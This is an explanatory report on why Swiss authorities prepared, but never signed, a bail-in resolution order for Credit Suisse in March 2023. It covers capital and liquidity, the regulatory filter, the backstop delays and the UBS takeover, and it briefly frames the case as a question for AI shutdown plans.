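# Credit Suisse in 2023: why a prepared resolution plan was not used, and what that implies for AI shutdown plans

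## How a failing global bank was meant to be wound up after 2008

Credit Suisse, founded in 1856, was one of Switzerland's two large international banks. At the end of 2022 it had about 50,000 employees and CHF 531 billion of assets. It was on the international list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world financial system. In March 2023 its customers withdrew so much money that it nearly became insolvent. On Sunday 19 March it agreed to a takeover by UBS, the other large Swiss bank, in a deal that the Swiss authorities arranged and the state backed.

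After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments worked out a procedure for winding up a failing global bank, and the Swiss authorities could have used it for Credit Suisse. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), which supervises the country's banks, had the order ready for signature that Sunday, according to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), but nobody signed it. AI developers and governments now write similar plans for halting or withdrawing an AI system that turns out to be dangerous, and they face the same question of whether anyone would carry them out when needed.

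Regulators call the banking procedure "resolution". The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial rules among the major economies, and its review *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) gives the standard definition: an authority manages the failing bank so that its vital services continue and shareholders and creditors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses. "Winding up" is a slightly misleading name for this. FINMA said the same of the German word *Abwicklung*, because the preferred plan for Credit Suisse would have kept the bank open, with new owners and eventually much less business.

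### Why a bank with enough capital can still fail

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100, of which 20 are cash and 80 are loans, and owes its depositors 90. The remaining 10 is its capital, which is the difference between its assets and its debts, not a reserve of cash. Capital is there to absorb losses. If borrowers default on 4, capital falls to 6 and the depositors are still safe.

Now suppose that no borrower defaults, but depositors ask for 40 in a single week. The bank pays out its 20 of cash and has to find 20 more. Its mortgages will not fall due for years, so it raises the money quickly by selling loans worth almost 29 at a 30 percent discount. That leaves loans of about 51 against deposits of 50, and nearly all the capital is gone. Depositors who expect this do best to withdraw before others do, so the fear of a run is enough to start one.

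Central banks exist partly to break this loop. A central bank can lend against the mortgages to a bank that is losing deposits, so that the bank does not have to sell them. This is called emergency liquidity assistance, and it usually requires good collateral.

A bank can satisfy its regulators and still be about to collapse for reasons other than a false rumour. *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), which the Swiss finance department commissioned from the Expert Group on Banking Stability, lists several. Capital and liquidity ratios are backward-looking and do not measure whether the bank's strategy is credible or its management competent. A group may have plenty of money in total while foreign supervisors keep part of it locked inside local subsidiaries. Or the supervisor may have been generous in what it counted as capital, and investors have noticed. In each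 of these cases, the depositors who leave know something that the ratios do not show, and it is much less clear than after a false rumour that a central bank loan will bring them back.

### Bankruptcy, bailout and the search for something else

When an ordinary firm cannot pay its debts, it goes bankrupt. A liquidator stops its business, collects what it owns and pays the creditors according to rank, often years later. If a large bank stops business this way, customers cannot reach their accounts, trading partners close their contracts and sell the collateral, and banks that lent to it come under suspicion. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went into bankruptcy in September 2008 with no accompanying measures and is still the standard example of a disorderly failure. The Expert Group on Banking Stability advised avoiding the liquidation of a systemically important bank whenever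 possible, because it could destabilise markets worldwide and cut off services that no other bank could take over in reasonable time.

Switzerland rescued UBS a few weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. UBS had lost heavily on securities backed by American subprime mortgages. The Expert Group on Banking Stability called this a classic solvency crisis because the assets really had lost their value, whereas Credit Suisse in 2023 was well capitalised by the official measures. Nordmann (2025), a member of the parliamentary committee that investigated the Credit Suisse affair, put the sum needed to take over UBS's bad assets at CHF 68 billion.

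Bailouts put the risk on taxpayers, and because they work, investors come to expect the next one. If lenders believe the state will always save a bank of a certain size, they lend to it at low interest rates and stop worrying about what it does with the money. So after 2008 governments wanted a way to let a big bank fail without a chaotic collapse like Lehman's or a state rescue like UBS's. Swiss politicians committed to making investors bear the losses the next time a large bank got into trouble.

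### The rules of 2011, 2012 and 2015

In November 2011, the G20 governments endorsed an international standard, the Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions. It mainly lists powers that every country should give to a resolution authority. The authority should be able to take control of a failing bank, dismiss its managers, move its business to another company or a temporary "bridge" bank, briefly stop its trading partners from cancelling their contracts, and write down its debts or convert them into shares. It should not need consent from shareholders or creditors for any of this.

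These powers have limits. Losses must follow the creditor hierarchy, the order in which investors lose money when a firm fails. Shareholders lose first, since they also collect the profits in good years, followed by holders of the riskiest bonds and then other creditors. Insured depositors have the strongest protection. Under Swiss law, a resolution must also leave no creditor worse off than a liquidation would have. Because a global bank has subsidiaries in many countries, the standard provides for each one to have a Crisis Management Group, in which the home authority and the main foreign ones plan together in advance.

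Switzerland revised its Banking Act early, in 2012, and set special requirements for systemically important banks on capital, liquidity, risk diversification and organisation. In its 2024 report, *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis*, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee counted the Swiss rules among the most advanced in the world until about 2015.

A power to convert debt into shares is of little use if a bank owes money only to its depositors. In November 2015 the Financial Stability Board therefore issued a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity. It requires global banks to hold, on top of their ordinary capital, a large amount of long-term debt that investors know an authority may convert into shares. Swiss banks mostly meet the requirement with bail-in bonds. According to Credit Suisse's *Form 6-K* (2023), a regulatory filing, the bank had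 to hold CHF 26.3 billion of this additional loss-absorbing capacity at the end of 2022 and held CHF 49.1 billion.

It matters which company in the group issues the bonds. Credit Suisse consisted of more than 1,100 companies. The holding company at the top, Credit Suisse Group AG, did no banking. It owned the parent bank, Credit Suisse AG, which owned the foreign subsidiaries and a separate Swiss bank with its own licence. The holding company issued the shares and the bail-in bonds, while customers had their deposits with the banks below it.

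This structure allows what regulators call a single point of entry. The home authority applies its powers only to the holding company and imposes the losses on the investors there, while all the operating companies stay open. Authorities in London, New York or Singapore then have no reason to break up the bank by seizing its local subsidiaries to protect local customers.

### One weekend, step by step

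FINMA's planners assumed they would see a failure coming two to four weeks ahead. They would use this time to finish the legal documents and settle matters with foreign authorities. The decisive steps would then follow over a weekend, between the close of trading on Friday and the opening of Asian markets around midnight on Sunday, Zurich time.

FINMA first has to find that the bank has reached the point of non-viability, meaning that it can no longer survive on its own. The Banking Act allows FINMA to step in if there is justified concern that the bank is overindebted or has serious liquidity problems, or if the bank has missed a deadline for meeting its capital requirements. Any one of these is enough, so a bank with excellent capital ratios can qualify because of liquidity problems alone. No ratio triggers the procedure automatically, so FINMA has to judge that the concern is justified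 and then act.

The next step is the valuation. The bank's staff draw up a fresh balance sheet for the group and its main companies, and FINMA uses it to work out whether converting the bonds would leave enough capital to cover later losses as well. Doing this quickly was known to be difficult, and by 2022 the two large Swiss banks were testing whether they could deliver the data for a bail-in within 12 hours, according to FINMA's *Focus on the large global Swiss banks*.

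With the figures in hand FINMA signs the order, and the bail-in itself follows in the sequence of the creditor hierarchy:

1. FINMA cancels the existing shares. Their owners lose everything.
2. It writes off the Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds. These count as bank capital even in normal times, and their contracts also contain triggers of their own, which can wipe them out without any resolution.
3. It converts the bail-in bonds into new shares. The bondholders lose their claim to interest and repayment, and they now own the bank.

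Depositors do not appear in the list, and neither do the ordinary creditors of the operating banks.

In the last step, the authorities can choose how many of the bonds to convert. FINMA planned to convert all of them. The Financial Stability Board thought that converting only some might have been enough to reopen Credit Suisse. But if the bank had then failed to win back its customers and used up the new capital, bankruptcy would have been the only option left.

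The order also changes who is in charge. The Financial Stability Board's summary says the rescued bank "would have had new management appointed", but FINMA's plan was narrower: it would have replaced the chair of the board of directors and kept the other directors and the executives for the time being. A restructuring agent would have overseen the restructuring, and FINMA would have temporarily suspended shareholders' rights so that the new owners could not undo the plan at their first meeting.

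A bail-in does not bring in any cash. Converting bonds into shares removes debt that the bank would have had to repay in future years, but it does not help the bank meet immediate withdrawals. Deposits will probably leave faster for a while after a bail-in because of the news coverage. The plan therefore needs large central bank loans, probably larger than the bank's good collateral can support. Other countries usually provide a public liquidity backstop, under which the central bank lends and the government guarantees the loan. Swiss law did not yet provide for one in March 2023.

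Foreign recognition of the Swiss resolution order must be secured by Sunday night. English law governed some of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds, and American investors held many of them. A Swiss order to cancel these bonds is legally secure only if the authorities and courts in Britain and the United States accept it, so the Crisis Management Group works on the documents well beforehand.

On Monday the bank opens under the same name. The authorities announce the new capital and the central bank loans. They also announce a business plan, because customers who left over doubts about the bank's future will want to know what is planned. FINMA intended Credit Suisse to sell or close most of its investment bank and concentrate on its Swiss business and on managing wealthy clients' money. That would have taken years, and much of the new capital was meant to pay for it.

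### Where the figure of 44 percent comes from

According to the Financial Stability Board, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday 20 March with a CET1 ratio of about 44 percent. This ratio, a bank's common equity divided by its risk-weighted assets, is the main measure of a bank's capital strength. Credit Suisse's requirement was about 10 percent, and 44 percent is so far outside the normal range that the figure is worth checking.

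In its filing for the end of 2022, the bank reported risk-weighted assets of CHF 251.0 billion and common equity of CHF 35.3 billion, a ratio of 14.1 percent. Cancelling the old shares does not reduce this equity, because the bank keeps the same assets and owes no more than before. The equity passes to new owners, and each franc of AT1 or bail-in debt that is eliminated adds a franc to it.

With the authorities' round numbers of CHF 16 billion for AT1 bonds and a little over CHF 50 billion for bail-in bonds, the total is about CHF 101 billion, or 40 percent. The exact figures in the filing give a slightly lower total. FINMA, however, arrived at CHF 111.2 billion after a capital gain of around CHF 73 billion, and the parts can be calculated from those two totals.

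| CHF billion | Credit Suisse filing, end of 2022 | Implied by the totals of FINMA |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity before the bail-in | 35.3 | about 38 |
| AT1 bonds | 14.7 | about 16 |
| Bail-in bonds | 49.1 | about 57 |
| Common equity after the bail-in | 99.1 | 111.2 |
| Share of risk-weighted assets (251.0) | 39.5% | 44.3% |

Most of the CHF 12 billion gap is in the bail-in bonds, probably because the two columns measure different things. The filing lists only debt that counted toward a regulatory requirement, which excludes bonds close to maturity. An authority that converts bonds into shares cancels the full amount owed, including any that didn't count toward the requirement. Book values probably explain some of the gap too, since the AT1 bonds have a face value of CHF 16 billion but appear in the filing at CHF 14.7 billion. That leaves a difference of about CHF 3 billion in common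 equity, which may come only from rounding in the CHF 73 billion figure and a later valuation date.

The fall in risk-weighted assets does not explain the difference. They were down to CHF 243.4 billion by the end of March, according to Credit Suisse (2023), but dividing FINMA's CHF 111.2 billion by that figure gives almost 46 percent. The authorities must have used a denominator close to December's.

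The 44 percent figure is therefore correct. On paper, it would have made Credit Suisse one of the best-capitalised large banks in the world, though none of the CHF 111 billion would have been new money.

### Three plans with similar names

The resolution plan is one of three documents that Swiss rules require for a global bank, and accounts of the crisis often confuse them.

The bank writes the recovery plan, FINMA approves it, and the government has no part in it. The plan covers the period when the bank is in difficulty but still runs its own affairs, and includes measures such as raising capital, stopping dividends or selling a division.

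FINMA writes the resolution plan using information from the bank. The plan covers the whole group, including foreign companies, and takes effect only if FINMA orders it. It sets out the steps for the weekend described above.

The Swiss emergency plan is the only option left if resolution fails and the group cannot be saved. The bank must show in the plan that deposits, short-term lending and payments inside Switzerland would continue without a break while the rest of the group went into bankruptcy. This is why there is a separate Swiss bank with its own licence. FINMA judged that even a successful emergency plan would have considerably damaged the economy and the country's reputation, and would have done little to help foreign customers.

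### Who holds which power

FINMA supervises the banks, and only it can order a resolution. It is independent of the government by law and does not need a minister's signature.

The Swiss National Bank (SNB), the central bank, monitors the stability of the financial system and decides which banks are systemically important. It also lends to banks in emergencies. It decides what collateral to accept and, before lending, asks FINMA to confirm that the bank is solvent.

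The Federal Department of Finance prepares banking legislation. The Federal Council, the seven-member government, can issue emergency law when existing law falls short, and it can commit federal money, for instance by guaranteeing the SNB's loans. The Finance Delegation, a small committee of parliament, must also approve any urgent commitment of money.

Two committees coordinate these institutions. FINMA's chief executive leads the Committee on Financial Crises, which includes senior officials from the SNB and the finance department. It normally meets twice a year, and in a crisis it prepares the options. Above it is the Steering Committee, which consists of the finance minister, who chairs it, and the heads of the SNB and FINMA. The Steering Committee coordinates strategy, but each institution keeps its own legal powers.

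FINMA had the legal authority to resolve Credit Suisse on its own, but a bail-in without central bank loans would have failed within days, and FINMA had no money to lend. The SNB could lend against good collateral. To lend beyond that, it wanted protection that only the Federal Council could provide. Because the public liquidity backstop was not yet law, the Federal Council could provide that protection only by emergency decree.

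## Credit Suisse's decline and the preparation of its resolution, 2012 to early March 2023

FINMA began drafting the order to resolve Credit Suisse in mid-October 2022, five months before the weekend in March 2023 when it could have signed the order. Its planners had counted on two to four weeks' warning. The supervisors used the extra time to finish most of the technical work, but the ministers who would have had to provide the money learned little about that work.

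### A decade of losses and scandals

Credit Suisse came through the 2008 crisis in better shape than UBS. It then spent more than ten years trying to shrink its investment bank, whose earnings were volatile, and to rely more on managing wealthy clients' money. Each new chief executive moved unwanted positions into a separate unit, which reported the losses from selling them, but earnings stayed volatile each time. FINMA concluded that the bank never carried out any of these strategies consistently.

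The Parliamentary Investigation Committee added up the bank's annual results for 2012 to 2022 and found a combined loss of CHF 32.3 billion. This figure is probably not based on the consolidated accounts, because the group's published net results for those years sum to a loss of only about CHF 2 billion. Over the same period the bank paid more than CHF 11 billion in fines, settlements and damages, and CHF 31.7 billion in variable pay, mostly bonuses. Variable pay never fell below CHF 1 billion a year, even when the bank made large losses.

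Credit Suisse went through several scandals in quick succession. It had arranged loans for Mozambique that ended in a corruption affair, and in 2019 the press found out that it had spied on its own employees. In March 2021 two of its business partners collapsed. Greensill Capital was a finance company whose loans Credit Suisse had packaged into funds and sold to clients. Archegos Capital Management was an American investment firm that had made huge bets on shares with money from several banks, and its failure contributed to Credit Suisse's loss for 2021. Credit Suisse's share price never recovered. Between 2020 and 2022 the chair and the chief executive each changed twice.

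From 2018 to 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed correction, 113 of them high-risk or critical. But it mostly set out its demands in annual letters, repeating some of them for years, and very rarely issued formal, enforceable rulings. FINMA's own explanation is that Swiss law gave it no power to impose fines and little influence over who ran the bank. Its limited use of formal rulings and its limited powers are probably both part of the explanation, since it could have issued more rulings under existing law, but they could not have made a bad strategy profitable.

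### The regulatory filter

The weakest company in the group was the parent bank, Credit Suisse AG. At the end of 2019, its stakes in subsidiaries had a book value of CHF 87 billion, so its capital depended heavily on what those subsidiaries were worth. Birchler's expert report for the parliamentary investigation, *Auswirkungen des regulatorischen Filters auf die Credit Suisse* (2024), explains how a concession by FINMA affected that capital.

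Under Swiss accounting rules, a company values a stake at its purchase price or its current value, whichever is lower. Credit Suisse AG had applied this rule to all its stakes together, so a gain on one subsidiary could offset a loss on another. A change in the law required it to value each stake separately, which would have reduced its capital by about CHF 15 billion. In 2017 FINMA agreed that the bank could add this amount back when calculating its regulatory capital, an adjustment supervisors called the regulatory filter.

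Suppose the parent paid 50 for a subsidiary that is now worth 40, and 30 for another that is now worth 45. Together they cost 80 and are worth 85, so the old method records them at 80. Valuing them separately records them at 40 and 30, which reduces the parent's capital by 10. The filter restores the 10 if the second subsidiary has at least that much unrecorded value, and here it has 15.

This condition made the filter dangerous. In the example, the subsidiaries can lose another 5 in value without reducing the parent's reported capital, but every further franc of loss reduces it by a full franc. According to Birchler, this is one reason the bank's position became critical only in mid-2022, and then did so quickly.

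FINMA had expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion. When the bank first used it, at the end of 2019, it was worth CHF 15.3 billion. Without it, the parent's capital ratio would have been 10 percent at that date and 5 percent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. By then the filter made up about half of the parent's reported capital. Credit Suisse published the amount every quarter, but in the running text of its regulatory disclosures and without showing how it had calculated the figure.

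FINMA knew about this. It had an audit firm check the valuations, and in April 2022 it was pressing the bank to strengthen the parent. The filter delayed action because it kept the parent formally within the rules, so neither FINMA nor the bank had to act. Outside investors, who might have demanded new capital, saw a ratio that looked adequate. In a press release on its findings, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) said that without the filter the bank would have fallen marginally short of its capital requirements in 2021 and significantly short in 2022. The committee considered the filter legal but questioned its usefulness. The SNB already had reservations about it in 2017.

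It is unclear how much difference an earlier capital increase would have made. Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024) described what parliament found as a regulatory blunder that prevented timely correction. Birchler is more cautious and thinks one can hardly judge whether the bank would have had to raise capital sooner and whether that would have saved it. Raising money in 2021 would at least have been easier than in November 2022, when Credit Suisse sold CHF 4 billion of new shares after customers had withdrawn more than CHF 100 billion.

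### August to October 2022: the first run

In mid-July 2022 FINMA told Credit Suisse's board that the bank's emergency measures were too weak for a sudden deterioration, and asked the bank to hold more liquid assets. The Committee on Financial Crises held its first special meeting on Credit Suisse on 3 August. On 23 August the Steering Committee heard about the problems and was told that the situation was still considered under control. Around the same time the Federal Council received a brief first notice.

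On 1 October an Australian journalist wrote on Twitter that a large international bank was close to collapse. The message did not name the bank, but many readers assumed it was Credit Suisse. In the first half of October, withdrawals by customers and trading partners reached CHF 12 to 15 billion a day, according to the Financial Stability Board. By 22 December the authorities had counted outflows of about CHF 130 billion since the start of October, more than a third of the CHF 370 billion in customer deposits the bank held at the end of September.

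The bank survived October without central bank loans because it still had the larger liquidity buffer it had built up during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, which FINMA expected it to keep. It held about CHF 230 billion of assets that it could quickly turn into cash, 180 percent of what the international liquidity rule required. Some of this money was not where the group needed it, and FINMA had to persuade foreign supervisors to let some subsidiaries fall below their local liquidity expectations so that the group could move it.

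The Committee on Financial Crises switched to crisis mode on 5 October. By the middle of the month FINMA was drafting the resolution order, the accompanying plan and the appointment of a restructuring agent. It also began preparing bankruptcy documents in case resolution failed. Because deposits were leaving so fast, it shortened its preparation time to between seven and ten days. The bank had to report every week how much cash it would need if it reached the point of non-viability.

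FINMA also brought in the Crisis Management Group, which already included the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the American deposit insurer. Two more American authorities joined in November. The New York State Department of Financial Services supervised the bank's New York branch and could decide what happened to the cash there. The Securities and Exchange Commission had to be involved because some of the new shares would have gone to American investors, so US securities law would have applied.

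### The valuation exercise of November 2022

In early November two rating agencies downgraded Credit Suisse again, and the authorities expected another wave of withdrawals. FINMA had already planned an exercise to test the valuation step of the resolution plan, and now decided to use the bank's real figures for it.

The bank calculated how the concrete plan would affect its balance sheet and income statement. The Swiss, American and British authorities analysed the results and discussed them with the bank over the weekend of 5 November, with about 70 officials involved. The estimate of a 44 percent CET1 ratio is based on this valuation and another in March 2023. The feared withdrawals did not happen.

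This rehearsal was unusually realistic because the authorities thought they might need the results within days. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee considered it successful and important for making resolution a realistic option in March. But it could not understand why only the Committee on Financial Crises, and not the Steering Committee, discussed the outcome. Officials from the finance department, FINMA and the SNB sat on the Committee on Financial Crises, the lower of the two, and could pass the result on. But the finance minister and the heads of FINMA and the SNB did not go through it together in the Steering Committee, which was meant for strategy.

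### The scenarios

Between October 2022 and March 2023 the authorities worked on five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Prepared by early March 2023 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The bank recovers on its own | New strategy, CHF 4 billion of new capital | By late November the Steering Committee doubted that it would work |
| Another bank buys it | List of four possible buyers, documents for a buyer to inspect | No negotiations with UBS; competition law |
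| Resolution | Draft order, tested valuation, foreign authorities informed | Central bank loans beyond the bank's good collateral |
| Bankruptcy with the Swiss emergency plan | An emergency plan that FINMA had approved | The consequences outside Switzerland |
| Temporary state ownership | A working group on the Swiss business | The legal basis |

According to The Swiss Times' *Several scenarios discussed for overcoming the CS crisis*, the Committee on Financial Crises also discussed on 15 October whether the federal government should put its own capital into the bank, but rejected the idea after a first analysis.

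From January 2023, officials at the SNB, FINMA and the finance department estimated what each scenario would cost the economy. They disagreed on whether the estimates should identify the best option or only show what would follow if a particular option became unavoidable. The work was unfinished in mid-March, and the results available by then had not reached the Federal Council.

FINMA and the SNB also disagreed about whether more liquidity would help, and they did not settle the question before March. The SNB argued in December that emergency loans make sense after a sudden loss of confidence but cannot repair trust that has been eroding for years. If that is right, it weakens the case for every scenario in which Credit Suisse would have continued under its own name, including resolution.

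### The backstop and the cancelled meeting

Most of the scenarios needed a public liquidity backstop. The Financial Stability Board had recommended one in 2016, and other major financial centres soon had theirs. FINMA and the SNB wanted Switzerland to follow by 2018 at the latest. The Federal Council settled the main features only in spring 2022 and gave the finance department until mid-2023 to prepare a draft for consultation. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee attributed the general slowdown in Swiss banking regulation after 2015 to concern for the competitiveness of the large banks. The government had also become more optimistic. Its 2017 risk report lowered the expected frequency of a systemically important bank failing from once every 3 to 10 years to once every 10 to 50 years, and officials restored the earlier estimate only in February 2023.

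An emergency decree could have filled the gap, and in early November 2022 the authorities came close to proposing one. On 1 November the Committee on Financial Crises and the Steering Committee concluded that they needed to consider it soon. On 2 November the chairman of the SNB gave the Federal Council its first detailed briefing on the withdrawals, and the Council scheduled a special meeting for 4 November. According to The Swiss Times, one possibility for that meeting was to create the legal basis for the backstop without activating it.

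The finance minister, Ueli Maurer, had the meeting called off on the evening of 2 November. He said that the situation had calmed somewhat and that the Steering Committee had decided against applying for the backstop, partly because Credit Suisse feared a bad public reaction. The parliamentary summary dates the Steering Committee's decision to 7 November, five days after the cancellation. On that date the committee rejected introducing the backstop and activating it at the same time.

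Credit Suisse's fear was reasonable. If a government creates an emergency loan facility by decree during a bank run, customers will guess which bank it is for. This is the best argument for passing such a law in quiet times, when people won't take it as a sign that a particular bank is in trouble. Because no law had been passed before the run, waiting could seem prudent every week. On 22 November the Federal Office of Justice confirmed to the Federal Council's finance committee that a decree would be lawful, but the government still did not issue one.

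The Parliamentary Investigation Committee believes that with a backstop already in place, the authorities could have stepped in that autumn to restore confidence without emergency law. That seems too optimistic, given the SNB's doubts about whether loans could restore trust in Credit Suisse. But the money for a resolution would at least have been legally available at the start of 2023.

### Loans the bank did not want

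Credit Suisse decided three times between October and December 2022 not to take emergency loans from the SNB. It also withdrew an application for a separate facility worth up to CHF 10 billion. One reason was that the bank would have had to disclose emergency loans and expected customers to see this as a sign of failure.

The bank had also not prepared enough collateral, which was a less visible problem. In the autumn, the SNB asked it to identify further assets it could pledge, but the loans Credit Suisse proposed did not meet its criteria. The SNB had no power to make a bank prepare collateral in advance. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that Credit Suisse had enough opportunity to do so but did not, though the committee also asked whether the SNB's criteria were too strict.

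FINMA had approved the bank's recovery plan, but the sale prices in it were far higher than the bank could get in the 2022 market. Managers also refused to consider some of the plan's larger measures, such as selling parts of wealth management or listing the bank's Swiss subsidiary on the stock exchange, because these would have damaged their core strategy.

### Non-meetings and spoken briefings

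From late October, Maurer and the SNB chairman held informal talks with the chairman of Credit Suisse outside the official crisis committees. The participants called them "non-meetings". The SNB chairman had already approached the chairman of UBS at a conference in Washington. Another non-meeting in October was about UBS's willingness to buy Credit Suisse.

One reason the talks were informal was that FINMA, as supervisor, was not allowed to negotiate a takeover with other banks. But it objected that the talks committed Credit Suisse to nothing, and joined only three of them. Neither FINMA nor the Committee on Financial Crises heard about all the talks or what the participants had discussed. FINMA organised the last one, on 29 December, and told Credit Suisse to produce a list of buyers, a plan for a rapid takeover by UBS and a data room, an online archive where a buyer can inspect a company's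 books. The bank confirmed in mid-January that the data room was ready. The sale, like the resolution, was therefore prepared in advance, though some of this work took place outside the formal structures. FINMA later judged that UBS could hardly have examined Credit Suisse in time without the preparation.

In 2022 the full Federal Council received information on Credit Suisse only orally, because Maurer feared that written papers might leak. The risk was serious, as a single social media message had helped set off a run. But ministers cannot weigh several complicated options from spoken updates, and both the full Federal Council and its finance committee complained about the practice.

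Maurer left office at the end of December without a proper handover of the files. In a short conversation on 19 December and two phone calls around Christmas, he told his successor, Karin Keller-Sutter, that the bank's situation was stable. On 28 December the chair of FINMA warned the SNB chairman that Credit Suisse was in extremely bad condition and that its liquidity had again deteriorated sharply.

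Keller-Sutter ended the non-meetings and informed her colleagues more often. The Federal Council received its first written document on Credit Suisse on 1 February 2023, but it was fairly general and did not include the cost estimates.

### 14 March 2023

January and February were calmer. Credit Suisse sold almost CHF 4 billion of long-term bonds and rebuilt some of its liquidity, and customers reacted little when it reported a loss of CHF 7.3 billion for 2022. Silicon Valley Bank failed in California on 10 March. On 14 March Credit Suisse published its annual report, four days late after questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and admitted "material weaknesses" in its financial controls. Customers withdrew CHF 2.7 billion that day, far less than on the worst days of October.

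By that evening FINMA had drafted a resolution order, tested a valuation method on the bank's real figures, and worked on the plan with American and British partners for five months. The backstop existed only as preparatory work for a decree. The Steering Committee had not agreed on a fallback if a sale failed, and most members of the Federal Council did not know what the officials thought each option would cost.

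## Five days in March 2023: from the run to the sale to UBS

Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, owned almost 10 percent of it. On Wednesday 15 March, a television interviewer asked Saudi National Bank's chairman, Ammar Al Khudairy, whether his bank might invest more. He answered "absolutely not", mainly because a shareholder with more than 10 percent would face additional regulation. The 10 percent threshold was not new, but investors were nervous after the American bank failures and took his answer to mean that Credit Suisse's largest shareholder would not help it again. Credit Suisse's shares fell by as much as 31 percent during the day. The price of insuring its debt against default for one year rose from about 8 percent of the insured sum to 37 percent.

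The run that followed involved more than depositors. According to the *Botschaft über den Nachtrag Ia zum Voranschlag 2023* (2023), the Federal Council's (Bundesrat) request for parliament to approve the rescue money, trading partners and the companies that settle payments and securities trades demanded more collateral from Credit Suisse and limited their business with it. The bank also had trouble supplying enough cash in the currencies it needed. Demands for collateral drain a bank much as withdrawals do, because it cannot pay depositors with assets it has pledged.

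### Wednesday: a deadline and a page of conditions

The Steering Committee met at noon. It decided to keep exploring every scenario and to have a solution by Sunday evening, before trading resumed in Asia. It also decided to contact UBS and Credit Suisse about a merger. Credit Suisse had listed four possible buyers in January, but the Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that UBS was the only realistic one.

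At 4 pm the Steering Committee met representatives of UBS in Zurich, and UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, gave them a single page of conditions. UBS could respond within hours because it had already studied a takeover. According to Slater, in *UBS board saw Credit Suisse takeover as "not desirable"*, UBS's board and a strategy committee had decided against one in February because they were worried about Credit Suisse's business performance, valuation and potential liabilities.

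The page dealt with restructuring, future capital requirements, approvals from Swiss and foreign authorities, public communication and state guarantees, and also mentioned writing off the AT1 bonds. The authorities had most difficulty with three demands: loans to UBS without matching collateral, a state guarantee against losses, and long-term relief from capital and liquidity rules. On Thursday they told UBS that they could meet some of its conditions only in part and others not at all. UBS sent back a longer list. By Sunday it had won the loss guarantee and, jointly with Credit Suisse, access to loans without ordinary collateral.

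On Wednesday evening, FINMA and the SNB announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the SNB would lend to it if necessary. The statement was accurate, but the heads of both authorities had spent part of the afternoon discussing a sale of the bank. At about 9 pm, Credit Suisse applied for emergency liquidity assistance for its Swiss subsidiary, and it announced the request during the night.

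The SNB approved the loans on Thursday morning. Together with another facility for short-term shortages, they came to about CHF 50 billion. That day, insuring the bank's debt for a year still cost almost 35 percent of the insured sum. The Bundesrat later wrote that the loans did not convince customers or markets but gave the authorities time to look for a lasting solution.

### Thursday: an unpublished ordinance

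The Federal Council met early on Thursday afternoon and adopted an emergency ordinance, a step it had put off in November. The ordinance took effect at 7 pm and created two new kinds of central bank loan.

One kind of loan, known as ELA+, did not require the usual collateral. Instead, the SNB would be paid before ordinary creditors if the bank went bankrupt, but after wages, social insurance contributions and insured deposits. The other kind came from the public liquidity backstop that Switzerland had been discussing for years. These loans ranked just behind ELA+, and the federal government guaranteed them.

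The preferential claims protected public money at the expense of the bank's other creditors. If Credit Suisse had still gone bankrupt, large depositors and ordinary bondholders would have had to wait until the SNB had recovered its loans.

The backstop needed approval from parliament's Finance Delegation because it committed up to CHF 100 billion of federal money, and that approval came only on Sunday. Credit Suisse applied for ELA+, which needed no such approval, on Friday morning as withdrawals accelerated, and the SNB agreed promptly.

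The ordinance also provided a legal basis for the loans, which the resolution plan had lacked since the autumn. Before the SNB could pay out a guaranteed loan, FINMA had to confirm that the bank was solvent or would be made solvent. The second condition fits a bank whose bonds FINMA is about to convert into shares. The Financial Stability Board confirms that Credit Suisse would have had access to the CHF 100 billion if it had been put into resolution.

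The Federal Council did not publish the ordinance until Sunday. Even the Federal Department of Finance's *Timeline for the takeover of Credit Suisse by UBS* (2023), which appeared in April, has no entry between 15 and 19 March. The secrecy may have had the same motive as the hesitation in November, which was fear of alarming customers. But the government later justified the guaranteed loans partly by their effect on confidence, and for three days they could have no such effect because customers did not know about them.

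### Friday and Saturday: the sale and the resolution order

Early on Friday the authorities spoke to the leaders of UBS and found no sign of an agreement. Immediately afterwards, they told the chairman and chief executive of Credit Suisse in a video call that FINMA saw only two options, a takeover by UBS or "liquidation". The word "liquidation" comes from the parliamentary committee's English summary and probably translates *Abwicklung*, the misleading German word for resolution.

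By Friday, FINMA had a draft of the resolution order and an English translation. Early that morning, Credit Suisse had delivered a revised restructuring plan that FINMA could approve. FINMA had by then cut the time it needed for final preparations to five days. On Saturday morning, the foreign authorities in the Crisis Management Group received near-final documents. FINMA had also told them about the possible merger.

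On the same day, the chair of FINMA asked Sergio Ermotti, a former chief executive of UBS, whether he would run Credit Suisse after a resolution. This went further than the plan FINMA described later, which would at first have replaced only the chair of the board. Ermotti instead returned to UBS as chief executive in April.

The resolution order was ready for signature on Saturday evening. In slides for the Centre de droit bancaire et financier's *Rapport de la CEP sur la débâcle de Credit Suisse* (2025), Alain Girard of FINMA summarized the parliamentary finding that the resolution was *prête et opérationnelle* (ready and operational).

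The sale was less far along. UBS and Credit Suisse hardly negotiated directly; UBS discussed its conditions with the authorities, who passed on the results. So little was happening that on Friday the State Secretary for International Finance had to call the heads of both banks to a meeting. The Competition Commission, which normally reviews mergers, first heard of this one on Friday. It could not examine a merger of the country's two largest banks in two days, so it agreed to let FINMA decide instead.

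On Saturday Credit Suisse suggested the American asset manager BlackRock as an alternative buyer, but BlackRock's management declined. Early that afternoon the UBS board agreed in principle to the merger, but it wanted more certainty about the parts of Credit Suisse that UBS did not intend to keep, because it expected them to cost a lot for many years. UBS knew little about these assets. In a filing quoted in the Cyprus Mail's *UBS says it was rushed into unwanted Credit Suisse rescue merger* (2023), it said it had less than four days to examine the bank.

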